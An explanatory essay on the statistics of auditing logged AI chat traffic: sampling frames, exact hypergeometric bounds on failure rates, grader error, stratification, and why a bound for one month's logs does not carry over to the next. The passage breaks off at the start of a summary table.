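# What a random sample of logged AI traffic proves, and what it does not prove about future traffic

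## Logs, random samples and the population a claim is about

An audit of an AI system's logs checks how the system behaved in use. The auditor examines records of what people typed and how the system replied, then reports how often the system did something it should not have done. Providers audit their own products. A bank or hospital that buys the service may also ask for an audit, as may an insurer or a regulator. Careful reading is slow and the logs are long, so the auditor usually works from a sample.

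In an invented example, the provider of a chat assistant logged 2,000,000 conversations in October. An auditor draws 3,000 of them at random, compares each with a written definition of failure, and finds no failures. She can state, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about one in a thousand of the October conversations failed. But the people who asked for the audit probably wanted to know about November's conversations, because they have to decide what to do with the assistant that month.

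### The list and the units on it

A log entry for one conversation typically holds the time, an account number, the user's messages, the replies, and the model version that produced them. It may also hold the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages) and a record of any tools the model used. The *logged population* is the finite, listed set of recorded inputs and outputs from which the auditor draws the sample. The *target traffic* is the set of inputs the claim is meant to cover. If the log covers October, the two are nearly the same for a claim about October but do not overlap for a claim about November.

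Deming (1968), in *Sample Surveys*, distinguishes the "universe", which is everything one wishes to study, whether or not it can be reached, from the "frame", which is the means of reaching it. One of his universes is the housewives aged 20 to 29 who will live in Detroit next year. Nobody can have a list of them, so the surveyor works from this year's list, which may not represent next year's population well.

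In an audit, the *sampling frame* is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. It may omit some of the traffic, because users delete their history or a partner's app stores its conversations in another database. Suppose that 60,000 October conversations were left out in this way, in addition to the 2,000,000 in the frame. They would make up about 3 per cent of the month's traffic. According to Deming, American city surveys missed roughly the same share of people when they left out trailers and dormitories. He thought that a surveyor could often accept such an omission, but warned that a frame is seriously flawed if it leaves out too much of an important class. The auditor cannot tell from the 3,000 sampled conversations whether the missing 60,000 are ordinary or include most of the month's failures.

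The auditor also has to say what she is counting. The *unit* can be a turn (one message and its reply), a conversation or a user, and the *failure rate* is the share of units that meet the written definition of failure. The same failures can give very different rates, depending on the unit. Suppose 400 October conversations failed, each in one turn out of ten, and all 400 came from one user among 100,000. The failure rate is one in 5,000 by conversation, one in 50,000 by turn and one in 100,000 by user, and all three figures are correct.

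The definition of failure needs the same care. Deming (1975), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, asked what "50 per cent wool" means on a blanket label. It could mean half wool on average over this blanket or over a month's production. It could mean half by weight, at a specified humidity. The top half of the blanket might be some other material. "Harmful reply" is at least as vague until somebody writes down which replies count and how a reviewer is to decide.

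Even then, the auditor can only learn from the sample what her own method would have found in the full set of logs. Deming's encyclopedia article calls this the "equal complete coverage", the result of examining every unit in the frame with the same people, definitions, procedures and care as in the sample. If the October reviewers cannot recognise a subtly wrong medical answer, they would also have missed it in a review of all 2,000,000 conversations. A larger sample does not fix this problem, and Deming remarked that it is often better to spend money on improving the questions and tests than on enlarging the sample.

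### Why 3,000 conversations can be enough

Reading 3,000 randomly chosen conversations can tell us much about a log of 2,000,000, because the size of the log hardly matters. Many people find this hard to believe. Deming answered the same doubt about national surveys with an analogy he credited to the statistician John Tukey. A cupful from a basket of well-mixed black and white beans gives a fairly accurate idea of the proportion that is black. The same cupful would do as well for a whole railway carload, provided somebody had mixed the carload thoroughly. Statisticians use random numbers to do the mixing.

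Full counts have sometimes confirmed earlier samples. When the earthquake of 1923 halted the tabulation of a Japanese census, officials tabulated the records of every thousandth household, and the full tabulation agreed with the sample much later. The October audit samples a larger fraction, about one conversation in 667.

Without the mixing, the argument fails, because a grocer can put the best apples on top and a provider can hand the auditor 3,000 conversations of its own choosing. Honest shortcuts can also bias a sample. Kerridge and Kerridge (1998), in *Statistics and Reality*, describe Deming's classroom demonstration, in which volunteers use a 50-hole paddle to scoop beads from a box of 4,000, of which 800 are red. A random draw would give 10 red beads on average. In Deming's records over the years, one set of beads gave averages between 9.2 and 9.6, while another set, scooped with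 another paddle, averaged 11.3. Chance does not produce gaps that large. The red beads presumably differed slightly from the white ones in size, smoothness or how readily they picked up static electricity.

The remedy is to number the beads and pick them using a table of random numbers. This is easier for an auditor of logs than for Deming's volunteers, because the rows of a database already have numbers. Taking the first 3,000 rows that the database returns, or everything from one server, would be equivalent to using the paddle.

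When she does use random numbers, the result does not depend on how the conversations came about, even if they cluster by user, repeat one another, or change character halfway through the month. The only chance in her calculation comes from her own random numbers. She could still get an unlucky draw, in which a list with many failures happens to yield 3,000 clean conversations, but she can compute that risk and reduce it by reading more conversations.

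### Four questions behind one percentage

"At most one in a thousand" is a short phrase, and readers tend to hear in it the answer to whatever they were wondering about. There are at least four things that they could be wondering about:

1. How often did the system fail in the October logs?
2. How often does the process behind those logs produce failures?
3. How often will the system fail in November?
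4. Can someone who is trying to make it fail succeed?

The October count is already fixed, though nobody knows it. A large enough team could find it by reading all 2,000,000 conversations.

No team could read every conversation the process might produce. The process includes the people who turned up in October, what they wanted, the model, the system prompt and any filters around it. Chat assistants commonly choose their words partly by chance, so running the same inputs again could give somewhat different replies and a different number of failures. Deming (1941), in *Some thoughts on statistical inference*, made the equivalent point about factories. An engineer who tests every article from last month's production still has only a sample of what the same machines would have produced if they had run again under the same essential conditions. Suppose the October team read every logged conversation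 and found no failures. The failure rate in the logged population would be exactly zero, but a process that fails on average once in five million conversations would still produce a month of this size with no failures about two times in three.

A forecast for November needs a further step because the process itself may change, in either of two ways. In an *input shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the system's response to any given input stays the same. For example, the provider might sign up a chain of pharmacies, making questions about doses common when they were rare in October. In a *response change*, the system responds differently to the same input, for example after a new model version or an edit to the system prompt. Under a pure input shift, the October replies remain good evidence of how the system handles each kind of question that October contained, but the proportions are out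 of date. After a response change, the October replies are evidence about a system that is no longer in service.

Tukey's cup works as a sample because the hand that fills it does not choose the beans, but an attacker chooses her inputs. If some wording makes the assistant fail and no user happened to enter it in October, that weakness adds nothing to the October failure rate, yet anyone who finds the wording can use it as often as they like. The provider needs to know whether such wording exists and how hard it is to find; its frequency in ordinary traffic is almost irrelevant.

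### Acting on the list or on the process

In his 1975 paper, Deming separated these questions without mathematics by sorting studies according to what people intend to do with the result. In an *enumerative* study, people will act on the material in the frame. For example, a buyer has a shipload of ore tested to decide what to pay for that shipload. Similarly, census counts are used to set how many representatives an area sends to Congress, which depends on how many people live there, not why they live there. In an *analytic* study, people will act on the process that produced the material, to get better results later. Trials of wheat varieties, drugs and manufacturing methods are analytic because their results guide what people will plant, prescribe or make in future.

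His test for telling the two kinds of problem apart was whether a complete count of the frame would settle the matter. It would in an enumerative problem, apart from flaws in the method of examination, but it would still be inconclusive in an analytic one.

The same 3,000 October readings can serve either purpose. If a contract obliges the provider to refund part of the October fee whenever more than one conversation in 500 failed, the audit is enumerative. The refund depends on conversations that have already taken place, and reading all of them would settle any dispute about how many failed. If the provider uses the readings to decide whether to keep the model running, the audit is analytic.

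The two decisions can go wrong in different ways. The ore buyer may pay too much or the seller may accept too little, and a sampler can make either error as unlikely as the two parties are willing to pay for. Someone choosing between two processes may regret adopting the new one or keeping the old one. Deming held that nobody can compute the risk of choosing the wrong process, because nobody can collect enough data to predict future conditions.

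Deming still allowed for forecasting. He described a railway hauling iron ore pellets, where two years of tests had found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. The engineers and accountants used the finding because they were confident that the next years would be much the same. Their confidence came from knowing the railway, and statistical theory could not have provided it. On this view, a calculation about the future always depends on an assumption that someone who knows the subject has to vouch for.

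Deming's 1941 paper describes the ideal stable universe as a bowl of physically similar numbered chips, thoroughly stirred, from which somebody draws blindfold and puts each chip back. If a process behaves like draws from such a bowl, past results support valid predictions about the next hundred or thousand. He added that this state seldom exists in experimental work, and that one cannot judge whether a process has reached it without a long run of readings, at least 100 by the criterion he cited. The auditor has drawn her sample properly from the October logs, but November's traffic does not exist yet, and the sample gives her no information about who will send it or what it will contain.

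Kerridge and Kerridge make the same point with typhoid. A doctor who wants to compare two antibiotics cannot sample the future patients who will need them. Any such study, they say, has one uncertainty from sampling, which standard theory can quantify, and another from predicting for a different time and group, which they call "unknown and unknowable". They say the uncertainty about the future is about ten times as large in most circumstances. They give no measurements for that ratio and allow that it may be reversed in parts of physics, so it is best read as the judgement of experienced practitioners. They also distinguish the two kinds of study by how exact the reasoning is, rather than by the action that follows, as Deming did. By their test, even the bead box becomes an analytic problem once somebody uses a paddle to draw the beads. An auditor can use Deming's test to identify a refund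 figure that somebody has reused as a forecast without saying so, and theirs to identify a carelessly drawn sample.

Survey researchers have always asked more than enumerative questions. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field on Statistics Canada's website, social scientists used survey samples from the beginning to answer questions that reached beyond the population sampled. Statisticians sometimes describe the results as estimates for a superpopulation, a random process assumed to have produced the data and to keep producing more.

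*Assumptions for Statistical Inference* (1993), by the statisticians Gerald Hahn and William Meeker, sets out the assumptions behind each kind of study. An enumerative study requires a frame that matches the population of interest and a random sample from that frame. An analytic study also requires that the process that produced the sampled units be the same as the process of interest. When that is in doubt, Hahn and Meeker regard a computed margin of error as a lower limit on the real uncertainty. In the October audit, the auditor can check the enumerative assumptions by asking the engineers whether the table is complete and by keeping a record of the random numbers. She cannot tell from the 3,000 conversations whether November will bring the same model, the same system prompt and the same sort of people.

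A random draw alone is therefore enough to estimate how often the system failed among the listed October conversations, by the written definition and in the reviewers' judgement. A *finite-population certificate* is a statement, with a given confidence, that the failure rate in the logged population is at most some value. The National Bureau of Standards used "certificate" differently. As Deming explained in 1941, it issued one for a piece of apparatus only if it would risk a prediction about how the apparatus would behave after it went back to its owner. A paper that merely recorded how the apparatus had behaved in the laboratory was a "report". In his example, a standard resistor, the Bureau certified a margin 50 times as wide as the variation in its own repeated measurements, relying on many years' experience with similar resistors. By the Bureau's usage, the October auditor can sign only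 a report on the basis of her random draw.

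## Computing the bound for the logged population

Before reading any October conversations, the auditor has to decide what the list includes, what counts as one unit, what counts as a failure, and how to draw the random sample. After that, the arithmetic is short.

### Freezing the list and making the draw

The provider exports the identifiers of all October conversations in the frame, one per row, in a fixed order. The auditor checks that no identifier appears twice. She then computes a cryptographic hash of the file (a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character) and leaves it with the client. If the hash also covers the text of the conversations, she can later check that any conversation the provider shows her matches the one it listed.

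She states the sampling unit at the same time. To estimate a failure rate per conversation, she draws conversations. For a rate per user, she would have to list and draw users, because people who chat a lot are overrepresented in a sample of conversations. The definition of failure must also be in writing by now, because reviewers who could revise it after seeing the borderline replies could change it until nothing counted as a failure.

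Election auditors can draw a random sample in a way that a suspicious loser will accept. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a reported election result against a random sample of paper ballots. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) describes the method used in Colorado, where officials roll a ten-sided die 20 times in public. The digits form a *seed*, which a program uses to generate a list of ballots to inspect. Nobody can predict the list before the rolls, and afterwards anyone can run the program again to check it. Officials must fix the order of the ballots before the seed is known, or someone could arrange them so that the program picks harmless ones. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) adds that the electoral commission should commit in advance to the program and to how it will choose the seed.

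According to *SOBA* (2011), which describes another ballot audit, officials should select the seed only once. Suppose 4,000 of the 2,000,000 conversations in October failed. A random sample of 3,000 would miss all of them about once in 400 draws. Without this rule, a provider could try 1,000 seeds in private and have about a 90% chance of finding such a sample, which it could then present as random.

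The auditor draws conversations without replacement, so none can come up twice, and reviewers label each one. Sometimes a user will have deleted a sampled conversation after the provider froze the list. The auditor should not substitute another, because the deleted conversations may be the worst ones. The cautious rule is to count each deleted conversation as a failure. Five of them in a sample with no other failures would raise the October bound from 0.10 to 0.35 per cent.

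### The exact bound

Let $N$ be the number of conversations on the list, $M$ the unknown number that failed, $n$ the number drawn and $X$ the number of failures among those drawn. If every set of $n$ conversations is equally likely to be the sample, $X$ follows the *hypergeometric distribution*:

$$P_M(X=x)=\frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{n-x}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator counts all possible samples of size $n$. The numerator counts the samples with exactly $x$ failures, which is the number of ways to pick $x$ of the $M$ failures times the number of ways to pick the other $n-x$ conversations from the $N-M$ that did not fail.

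A clean sample is easier to follow draw by draw. The first conversation is clean with probability $1-M/N$. If it was clean, the second is clean with probability $1-M/(N-1)$, because one good conversation has left the list, and so on:

$$P_M(X=0)=\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{M}{N-j}\right)$$

With $N$ = 2,000,000 and $n$ = 3,000, this product is about 0.22 if 1,000 conversations failed, so a clean sample would not be very surprising. The product is just above 0.05 if 1,994 failed and just below 0.05 if 1,995 did. The auditor therefore rules out 1,995 or more failures and reports that at most 1,994 of the October conversations, or 0.0997 per cent, failed.

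If reviewers find $x$ failures, the bound is the largest $M$ for which $P_M(X \le x)$ exceeds 0.05. For three failures, the bound is about 5,160 conversations, or 0.26 per cent, although the best single estimate would be 2,000.

This rule gives a bound below the true $M$ in at most 5 per cent of samples. The bound is too low only when the sample contains so few failures that the probability of finding that many or fewer was 5 per cent or less. The largest such count and all the counts below it therefore have a combined probability of at most 5 per cent.

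Many auditors use the binomial distribution instead, which treats the draws as independent, as if each conversation went back on the list after being read. For a clean sample they solve $(1-p)^{3000}=0.05$ and get a failure rate $p$ of 0.0998 per cent, or about 1,996 conversations, compared with 1,994 by the exact method. Clopper and Pearson published the binomial method in 1934, and bounds of this kind are named after them. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) credits Konijn and Buonaccorsi with later proposing the corresponding method for draws without replacement. The "rule of three" is a quick approximation that puts the bound at about $3/n$ after $n$ clean readings, which here is 0.1 per cent or 2,000 conversations.

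Both versions given here are one-sided, so the whole 5 per cent goes to the risk of reporting too low a bound. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allots half of it to the opposite error, which raises the upper end for the clean October sample to 0.12 per cent. An audit report should therefore say which version it uses. General-purpose formulas can give much looser bounds. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) derives intervals for $M$ from tail inequalities, which are easy to compute but need not be tight. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, would give 2.2 per cent for 3,000 clean readings, over 20 times the exact bound.

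The exact bound is noticeably lower than the binomial bound when the sample is a large share of the log. Suppose the log held only 6,000 conversations and the auditor read 3,000 of them without finding a failure. Any given failure would have had a 50 per cent chance of being in the sample, and if there were five failures, the sample would have missed all of them only about one time in 32. The exact bound is four conversations, or 0.067 per cent. The binomial bound stays at 0.0998 per cent because it does not account for how much of the log the auditor has read.

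If the auditor reads everything, $X$ equals $M$ and there is no sampling error. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) has officials who are still in doubt keep drawing ballots, and if none are left, the audit has become a full recount. On the October list, the 95 per cent bound would reach zero slightly before the auditor had read everything, after 1,900,000 clean readings, because even a single failure would by then have had a 95 per cent chance of being found.

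### What the 95 per cent refers to

The confidence level describes how the method performs over repeated draws from the same list. If 1,000 auditors each independently drew a random sample from the October log and computed a 95% bound, on average at least 950 of them would report a bound no lower than the true number of failures, $M$. The definition that Bartroff and colleagues use requires this for every possible $M$, so the auditor does not need a prior guess about how many failures October had.

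The October count is a fixed number, so the sample alone does not give a 95 per cent probability that it is 1,994 or less. Such a probability would also depend on someone's prior opinion about the count. If 200 conversations failed, about three in four of the 1,000 auditors would draw a clean sample, and all 1,000 would report a bound above the true count.

The calculation needs no assumption about how users behave, because $M$ is a count on a fixed list and the only randomness comes from how the sample is drawn. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) calls this the design-based framework, in contrast to the superpopulation framework. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to split the error of an estimate into two parts, the gap between the sample and the full list and the gap between the list and the process that produced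 it. Reading more conversations reduces only the first gap.

The formula still assumes that the sampling frame is complete, that the provider cannot influence the draw, and that the labels are correct. The auditor meets the second condition by using dice to draw the sample.

### Conversations missing from the list

Users delete conversations or opt out of having them used, and contracts with business customers often forbid the provider to read theirs. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) excluded all three kinds of conversation from their sample in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Each exclusion shrinks the population that the bound covers. The bound is still correct for the conversations that remain, but the people who asked for the audit may think it covers the whole service.

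The export date also affects which conversations the list contains. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, Anthropic at that time kept consumer conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out and for five years otherwise. If a provider with such a rule froze its October list in mid-December, the list would contain no conversations from users who had opted out.

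Suppose again that 60,000 October conversations are outside the frame. If the auditor assumes nothing about them, she has to allow for the possibility that all 60,000 failed. The bound for the whole month is then 61,994 failures in 2,060,000 conversations, or 3.0 per cent, which is 30 times the bound for the list. If she assumes that at most 1 per cent of the missing conversations failed, the bound falls to 0.13 per cent. But the sample gives her no grounds for that assumption, and people may be especially likely to delete a conversation that went badly.

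Sometimes nobody knows how much traffic is missing from the frame. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) deals with a similar problem in elections, where the manifest (the list of where the ballots are) may be inaccurate. It uses part of the permitted error probability to check the manifest and leaves the rest for the audit itself. An auditor of logs could do the same if she had an independent record of all conversations, such as a billing ledger. Suppose she drew 1,000 ledger entries at random and found every one in the frame. She could then say with 99 per cent confidence that at most 0.46 per cent of the traffic is missing. If she used the remaining four percentage points of error for the clean sample of 3,000, the bound on the failure rate within the frame would be 0.107 per cent. Even if every missing conversation failed,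 the rate over the whole ledger would be at most about 0.57 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

### Graders who miss failures

A grader, whether a person or a model, can make two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of true failures that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. Write $s$ and $c$ for the two, $\theta$ for the true failure rate and $p$ for the rate of flags. Flags come from real failures and from false alarms, so $p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as graders:

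$$\theta=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

When failures are rare, even a few false alarms can outnumber them. A grader with a specificity of 99.9 per cent will raise about three false alarms in 3,000 good conversations. But a second reviewer can quickly recheck so few flags, which brings $c$ close to 1 and leaves only the missed failures to correct for.

Suppose the October grader misses a fifth of failures, so $s$ = 0.8. A clean sample then shows that at most 1,994 conversations on the list contain a failure this grader would flag. Dividing by 0.8 gives an upper bound of about 2,490 conversations with any failure, or 0.125 per cent of the list. She would get about the same bound from a clean sample of 2,400 conversations read by a perfect grader.

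In practice she has to estimate the 0.8. She could mix 100 known failures into the reviewers' pile and count how many they flag. If they catch 80, she can be 97.5 per cent confident that their sensitivity is at least 71 per cent. She then computes the bound for the clean sample at 97.5 per cent confidence, which gives 0.123 per cent, and divides it by 0.71. The resulting bound is about 0.17 per cent, or 3,500 conversations, with overall confidence of 95 per cent.

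*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general interval that includes the uncertainty from such calibration data. In one of its examples, it takes about 200 human-labelled cases to narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points, even with unlimited machine-graded data. An interval that wide may be good enough for a benchmark score, but it is of no use for a rate near one in a thousand.

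A clean result means very little without an estimate of the check's sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an ordering assistant for a coffee brand whose automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The check reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In a larger set of 220 conversations, a language model had noted suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected its notes to the check. Because the check caught none of the 23 defects, its sensitivity could be zero, and dividing by zero gives no bound. The test conversations came from a script that favoured difficult cases, so the results are weak evidence about other products.

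Human readers also miss defects. Two annotators independently labelled 80 of these conversations. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one annotator had missed a real defect.

The known failures also have to resemble the real ones. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid when the mix of cases changes, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether those rates stay the same when the model being graded changes. He used sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. The correction divides by this number, so when it is small, a small error in it can change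 the result greatly. The October auditor should therefore test her graders on replies from the October system, even if somebody has already tested them on its predecessor.

### Reading more where failures matter

A simple random sample usually contains few conversations from small groups. Suppose a classifier has marked 40,000 October conversations, 2 per cent of the list, as medical. About 60 of them will be in the sample of 3,000. If all 60 are clean, the 95 per cent bound for the medical group is still 4.9 per cent.

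In a *stratified* draw, the auditor divides the list into groups beforehand and samples each separately. She might read 1,000 medical conversations and 2,000 others. If all are clean, the bound for the medical group falls to 0.3 per cent. The bound for the whole list rises from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent, because she now reads a smaller share of the other conversations and all the failures could be among them. Each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence on its own, but the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10 per cent.

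Mistakes by the classifier do not invalidate these bounds. They only mean that "medical" has to be read as "marked medical by this classifier".

Skalnes and Oberst describe a standard rule for estimating the overall rate, which makes the number of draws from each group proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation. If medical conversations failed 25 times as often as others, their standard deviation would be about five times as large, and the rule would assign them roughly 280 of the 3,000 readings. An auditor who reads 1,000 medical conversations uses the extra readings to support a separate statement about that group.

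She can also give each conversation its own chance of selection, such as a higher one if it looks suspicious. She then has to weight each result by the inverse of that chance, because the raw share of failures in such a sample would be too high. If she randomly selects or skips each conversation independently, the sample size will vary. Skalnes and Oberst recommend a method that keeps the size fixed and show that, in large samples, it is never less precise.

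### Automated labels with a human check

A language model can label all 2,000,000 conversations at a cost that would pay for only a small number of human readings. Its labels will contain errors, but the auditor can measure their net effect on a random subset. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea for many kinds of estimate and include a version for a fixed, finite list. Write $f_i$ for the automated label of conversation $i$ and $y_i$ for the human one, with 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

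$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(f_i-y_i)$$

where $S$ is the random subset that people have checked. The first term is the share of the whole list that the model flags. It has no sampling error, because the model has labelled everything. The second term is the model's average error in the subset, and all the uncertainty comes from there. Survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator.

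If failure is defined more broadly, for example as any factual error, the model might flag 100,000 conversations, or 5 per cent. If people then check 3,000 conversations drawn at random from the whole log and find 12 false alarms and 30 missed errors, the average of $f_i-y_i$ is $-18/3000$, or $-0.6$ per cent. The corrected estimate is therefore 5.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5.2 to 6.0 per cent. The human labels alone would give an interval about twice as wide, and the auditor would need about 11,400 of them to match the narrower one.

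The method doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but the model has to be final before the human labels come in. If its developers tuned it on the same 3,000 conversations, its errors on them would be smaller than its errors on the rest of the list.

For the original October question, using the automated labels could raise the upper bound. Suppose the model flags 10,000 conversations, or 0.5 per cent, and the human sample contains 15 of them, all false alarms. The corrected estimate is zero, but the usual interval around it extends to 0.25 per cent, compared with 0.10 per cent from the human labels alone, because the false alarms add more noise than the model's labels remove. That interval also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when events are rare. Angelopoulos and colleagues point to an alternative that is valid for any sample size.

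It would be better to treat the flagged conversations as a stratum. If people read all 10,000 of them, no sampling error remains in that group. If they also read 3,000 of the unflagged conversations and found no failures, that would limit the failures the model missed to about 0.1 per cent of the unflagged group. Wu and colleagues let the model choose which conversation to label next, and update it as labels arrive. Their estimate stays unbiased if every remaining conversation keeps some minimum chance of selection, but its confidence interval again relies on large samples. In their experiments on eight datasets, simpler methods, including plain random sampling, sometimes did better.

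## Extending the claim to next month

The October audit shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 1,994 of the 2,000,000 logged conversations failed. To apply that figure to November, the auditor needs an assumption that connects the two months. People often make the usual assumption without noticing because it is so convenient.

### The superpopulation assumption

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. The superpopulation assumption is that every conversation in October and November is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution, in which a failure has probability $\theta$. "Independent" means that a failure in one conversation does not change the probability that any other will fail. "Fixed" means that $\theta$ is the same on 1 October and on 30 November. Wu and colleagues make this assumption about the units on a single list when they extend their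 estimates from the list to the process that generated it.

A weaker assumption is often enough. Conversations are *exchangeable* if reordering them does not change the probability of any pattern of failures. Such conversations may depend on one another, but October's cannot differ systematically from November's.

Under either assumption, extending the claim to November barely raises the bound. If the draws are independent, the 95 per cent bound on $\theta$ is the binomial bound of 0.0998 per cent, compared with 0.0997 per cent for the October log. If the 3,000 conversations the auditor read are exchangeable with the 2,000,000 that will arrive in November, she can treat them as a random sample from a pool of 2,003,000. The hypergeometric calculation then gives an upper bound of 1,997 failures in November, three more than the bound for October. She has read no November conversations, so only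 the assumption connects her sample to that month.

*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2025) describes how a superpopulation can be viewed as an approximation to a finite population so large that the sample is a vanishing fraction of it. October's conversations would then be a tiny sample from an enormous population of possible conversations. But nobody drew them at random from such a population. They are the conversations that came in that month.

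Ding, Li and Miratrix (2017), in *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference*, call the assumption of independent draws from an infinite population "typically untenable" but still find it useful. They show that in randomized experiments it yields margins of error that are never too small for the finite group that took part, though they may be too large. Bai and colleagues warn that margins tightened for the finite group will generally be too small for the infinite population. An auditor can therefore safely quote a bound for the process as a bound for the October list, but not the reverse.

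### Four errors in one forecast

Write $\hat p$ for the failure rate in the sample, and $p_{\text{Oct}}$ and $p_{\text{Nov}}$ for the rates in the two full logs. Let $\theta$ be the long-run rate of the process as it ran in October, and $\theta'$ its long-run rate as it runs in November. If the auditor uses the sample rate as her forecast, her error is

$$p_{\text{Nov}}-\hat p=\underbrace{(p_{\text{Oct}}-\hat p)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(\theta-p_{\text{Oct}})}_{\text{October's departure}}+\underbrace{(\theta'-\theta)}_{\text{change in process}}+\underbrace{(p_{\text{Nov}}-\theta')}_{\text{November's departure}}$$

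Suppose that 65 in every 100,000 October conversations failed, or 1,300 in all. A random sample of 3,000 would contain no failures about one time in seven, so $\hat p$ could well be zero. Suppose also that the long-run rate was 55 per 100,000, that a new system prompt raised it to 75, and that November's actual rate was 80. A forecast of zero for November is 80 per 100,000 too low. Sampling error contributes 65 of that, October's excess over the old long-run rate subtracts 10, the new prompt adds 20, and November's excess over the new long-run rate adds 5.

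Random sampling controls only sampling error. If reviewers had correctly labelled all 2,000,000 October conversations, the auditor would know the figure of 65 exactly, but it would still be 15 too low as a forecast.

Monthly departures from the long-run rate can be ignored if conversations are independent. With a long-run rate of 55 per 100,000, the rate in a month of 2,000,000 independent conversations has a standard deviation of about 1.7 per 100,000. But conversations in the same month share a model version, a system prompt, a season and the news, and a faulty update can make thousands of them fail together.

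A similar problem arises in surveys that sample clusters, such as patients from the same hospital. *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys* (Graubard and Korn, 2002) reports that with cluster sampling, the standard formulas can dramatically understate how much results would vary across a superpopulation, even when the survey reaches only a small share of the individuals. A formula based on the random draw counts only the variation between possible draws from the same list. All 3,000 of the auditor's readings come from the October log, so such a formula leaves out any variation between months.

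The stratified audit has the same problem to a smaller degree. Graubard and Korn show that removing the finite population correction does not by itself make a stratified margin of error valid for the superpopulation. In the October log, 2 per cent of conversations were medical, and the auditor treats that share as fixed. Another month from the same process could have a different share, and therefore a different overall failure rate.

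### Six fully labelled months

To learn how much the failure rate varies from month to month, the auditor needs data from several months. Suppose the provider had labelled all 2,000,000 conversations in each month from May to October and found failure rates of 40, 55, 48, 70, 52 and 65 per 100,000. The mean is 55 and the standard deviation is about 11. These rates have no sampling error because reviewers read every conversation.

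The auditor wants a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain a future observation. A confidence interval is meant to contain a fixed quantity that already exists, such as the October failure rate. If the conversations were independent draws from one process, the six months would form a single sample of 12,000,000, and the standard deviation for one month would be the 1.7 given above. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{1+1/6}$, to allow for error in the six-month mean, and then by 1.96 gives an interval of 55 plus or minus 3.5.

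Four of the six monthly figures used to calculate this interval fall outside it. The months vary more than six times as much as independent draws would. Chance would almost never produce that much extra variation, so the assumption of independence does not hold for the provider's own figures.

The alternative is to treat each month as one draw. With $k$ months, mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95 per cent prediction interval is

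$$\bar x\pm t_{k-1}\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The 1 under the square root represents the next month's own variation, and the $1/k$ represents the uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier $t_{k-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. For six months it is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, because six values give only a rough estimate of $s$. The result is $55 \pm 2.57 \times 11.0 \times 1.08$, or about 24 to 86 failures per 100,000. If the auditor only needs an upper limit, the one-sided version gives an upper limit of 79.

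The interval from twelve million labelled conversations is therefore about nine times as wide as the one calculated by assuming independence. For estimating the long-run rate, each month of 2,000,000 conversations provides only about as much information as 45,000 independent ones.

The formula also shows why October alone cannot support such a forecast. The standard deviation $s$ is the square root of a sum of squares divided by $k-1$, and with one month that divisor is zero. The auditor can describe the variation within October, but she cannot tell from it how October compares with other months. Splitting October into days would show how much days differ within one month, but it would miss anything that changes slowly or that stayed the same all through October and changes on 1 November.

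With only two months, the formula gives an interval too wide to be of much use, because $t_1$ is 12.7. September's 52 and October's 65 alone would give an interval from zero to about 200. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, twelve months would reduce the margin from 31 to about 25, but no number of months would bring it below about 22, because November will vary as the other months did.

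Small monthly samples would not reveal this variation. At these rates, a random sample of 3,000 conversations contains one or two failures on average, and chance alone gives its failure rate a standard deviation of about 43 per 100,000, which would hide a real difference of 11 per 100,000 between months. The auditor would have to read about 45,000 conversations a month to reduce the sampling noise to the size of the variation she wants to measure.

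The wider interval still assumes that monthly rates are exchangeable and roughly normally distributed, and nobody can check the normality assumption with six values. If the auditor assumes only exchangeability, she can say that the next month has at most a one in seven chance of being the highest of the seven. The next month's rate would then be no higher than the worst so far, 70, with about 86 per cent probability. She would need 19 past months to raise that to 95 per cent.

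The other assumption is that the months are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In this example, the first three months average 48 and the last three average 62. This increase could be a trend, or it could be chance, because a straight line through six scattered points often slopes this much. An interval that allows for a straight-line trend runs from 34 to 104.

| What the auditor assumes | 95% interval for November, failures per 100,000 |
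|---|---|
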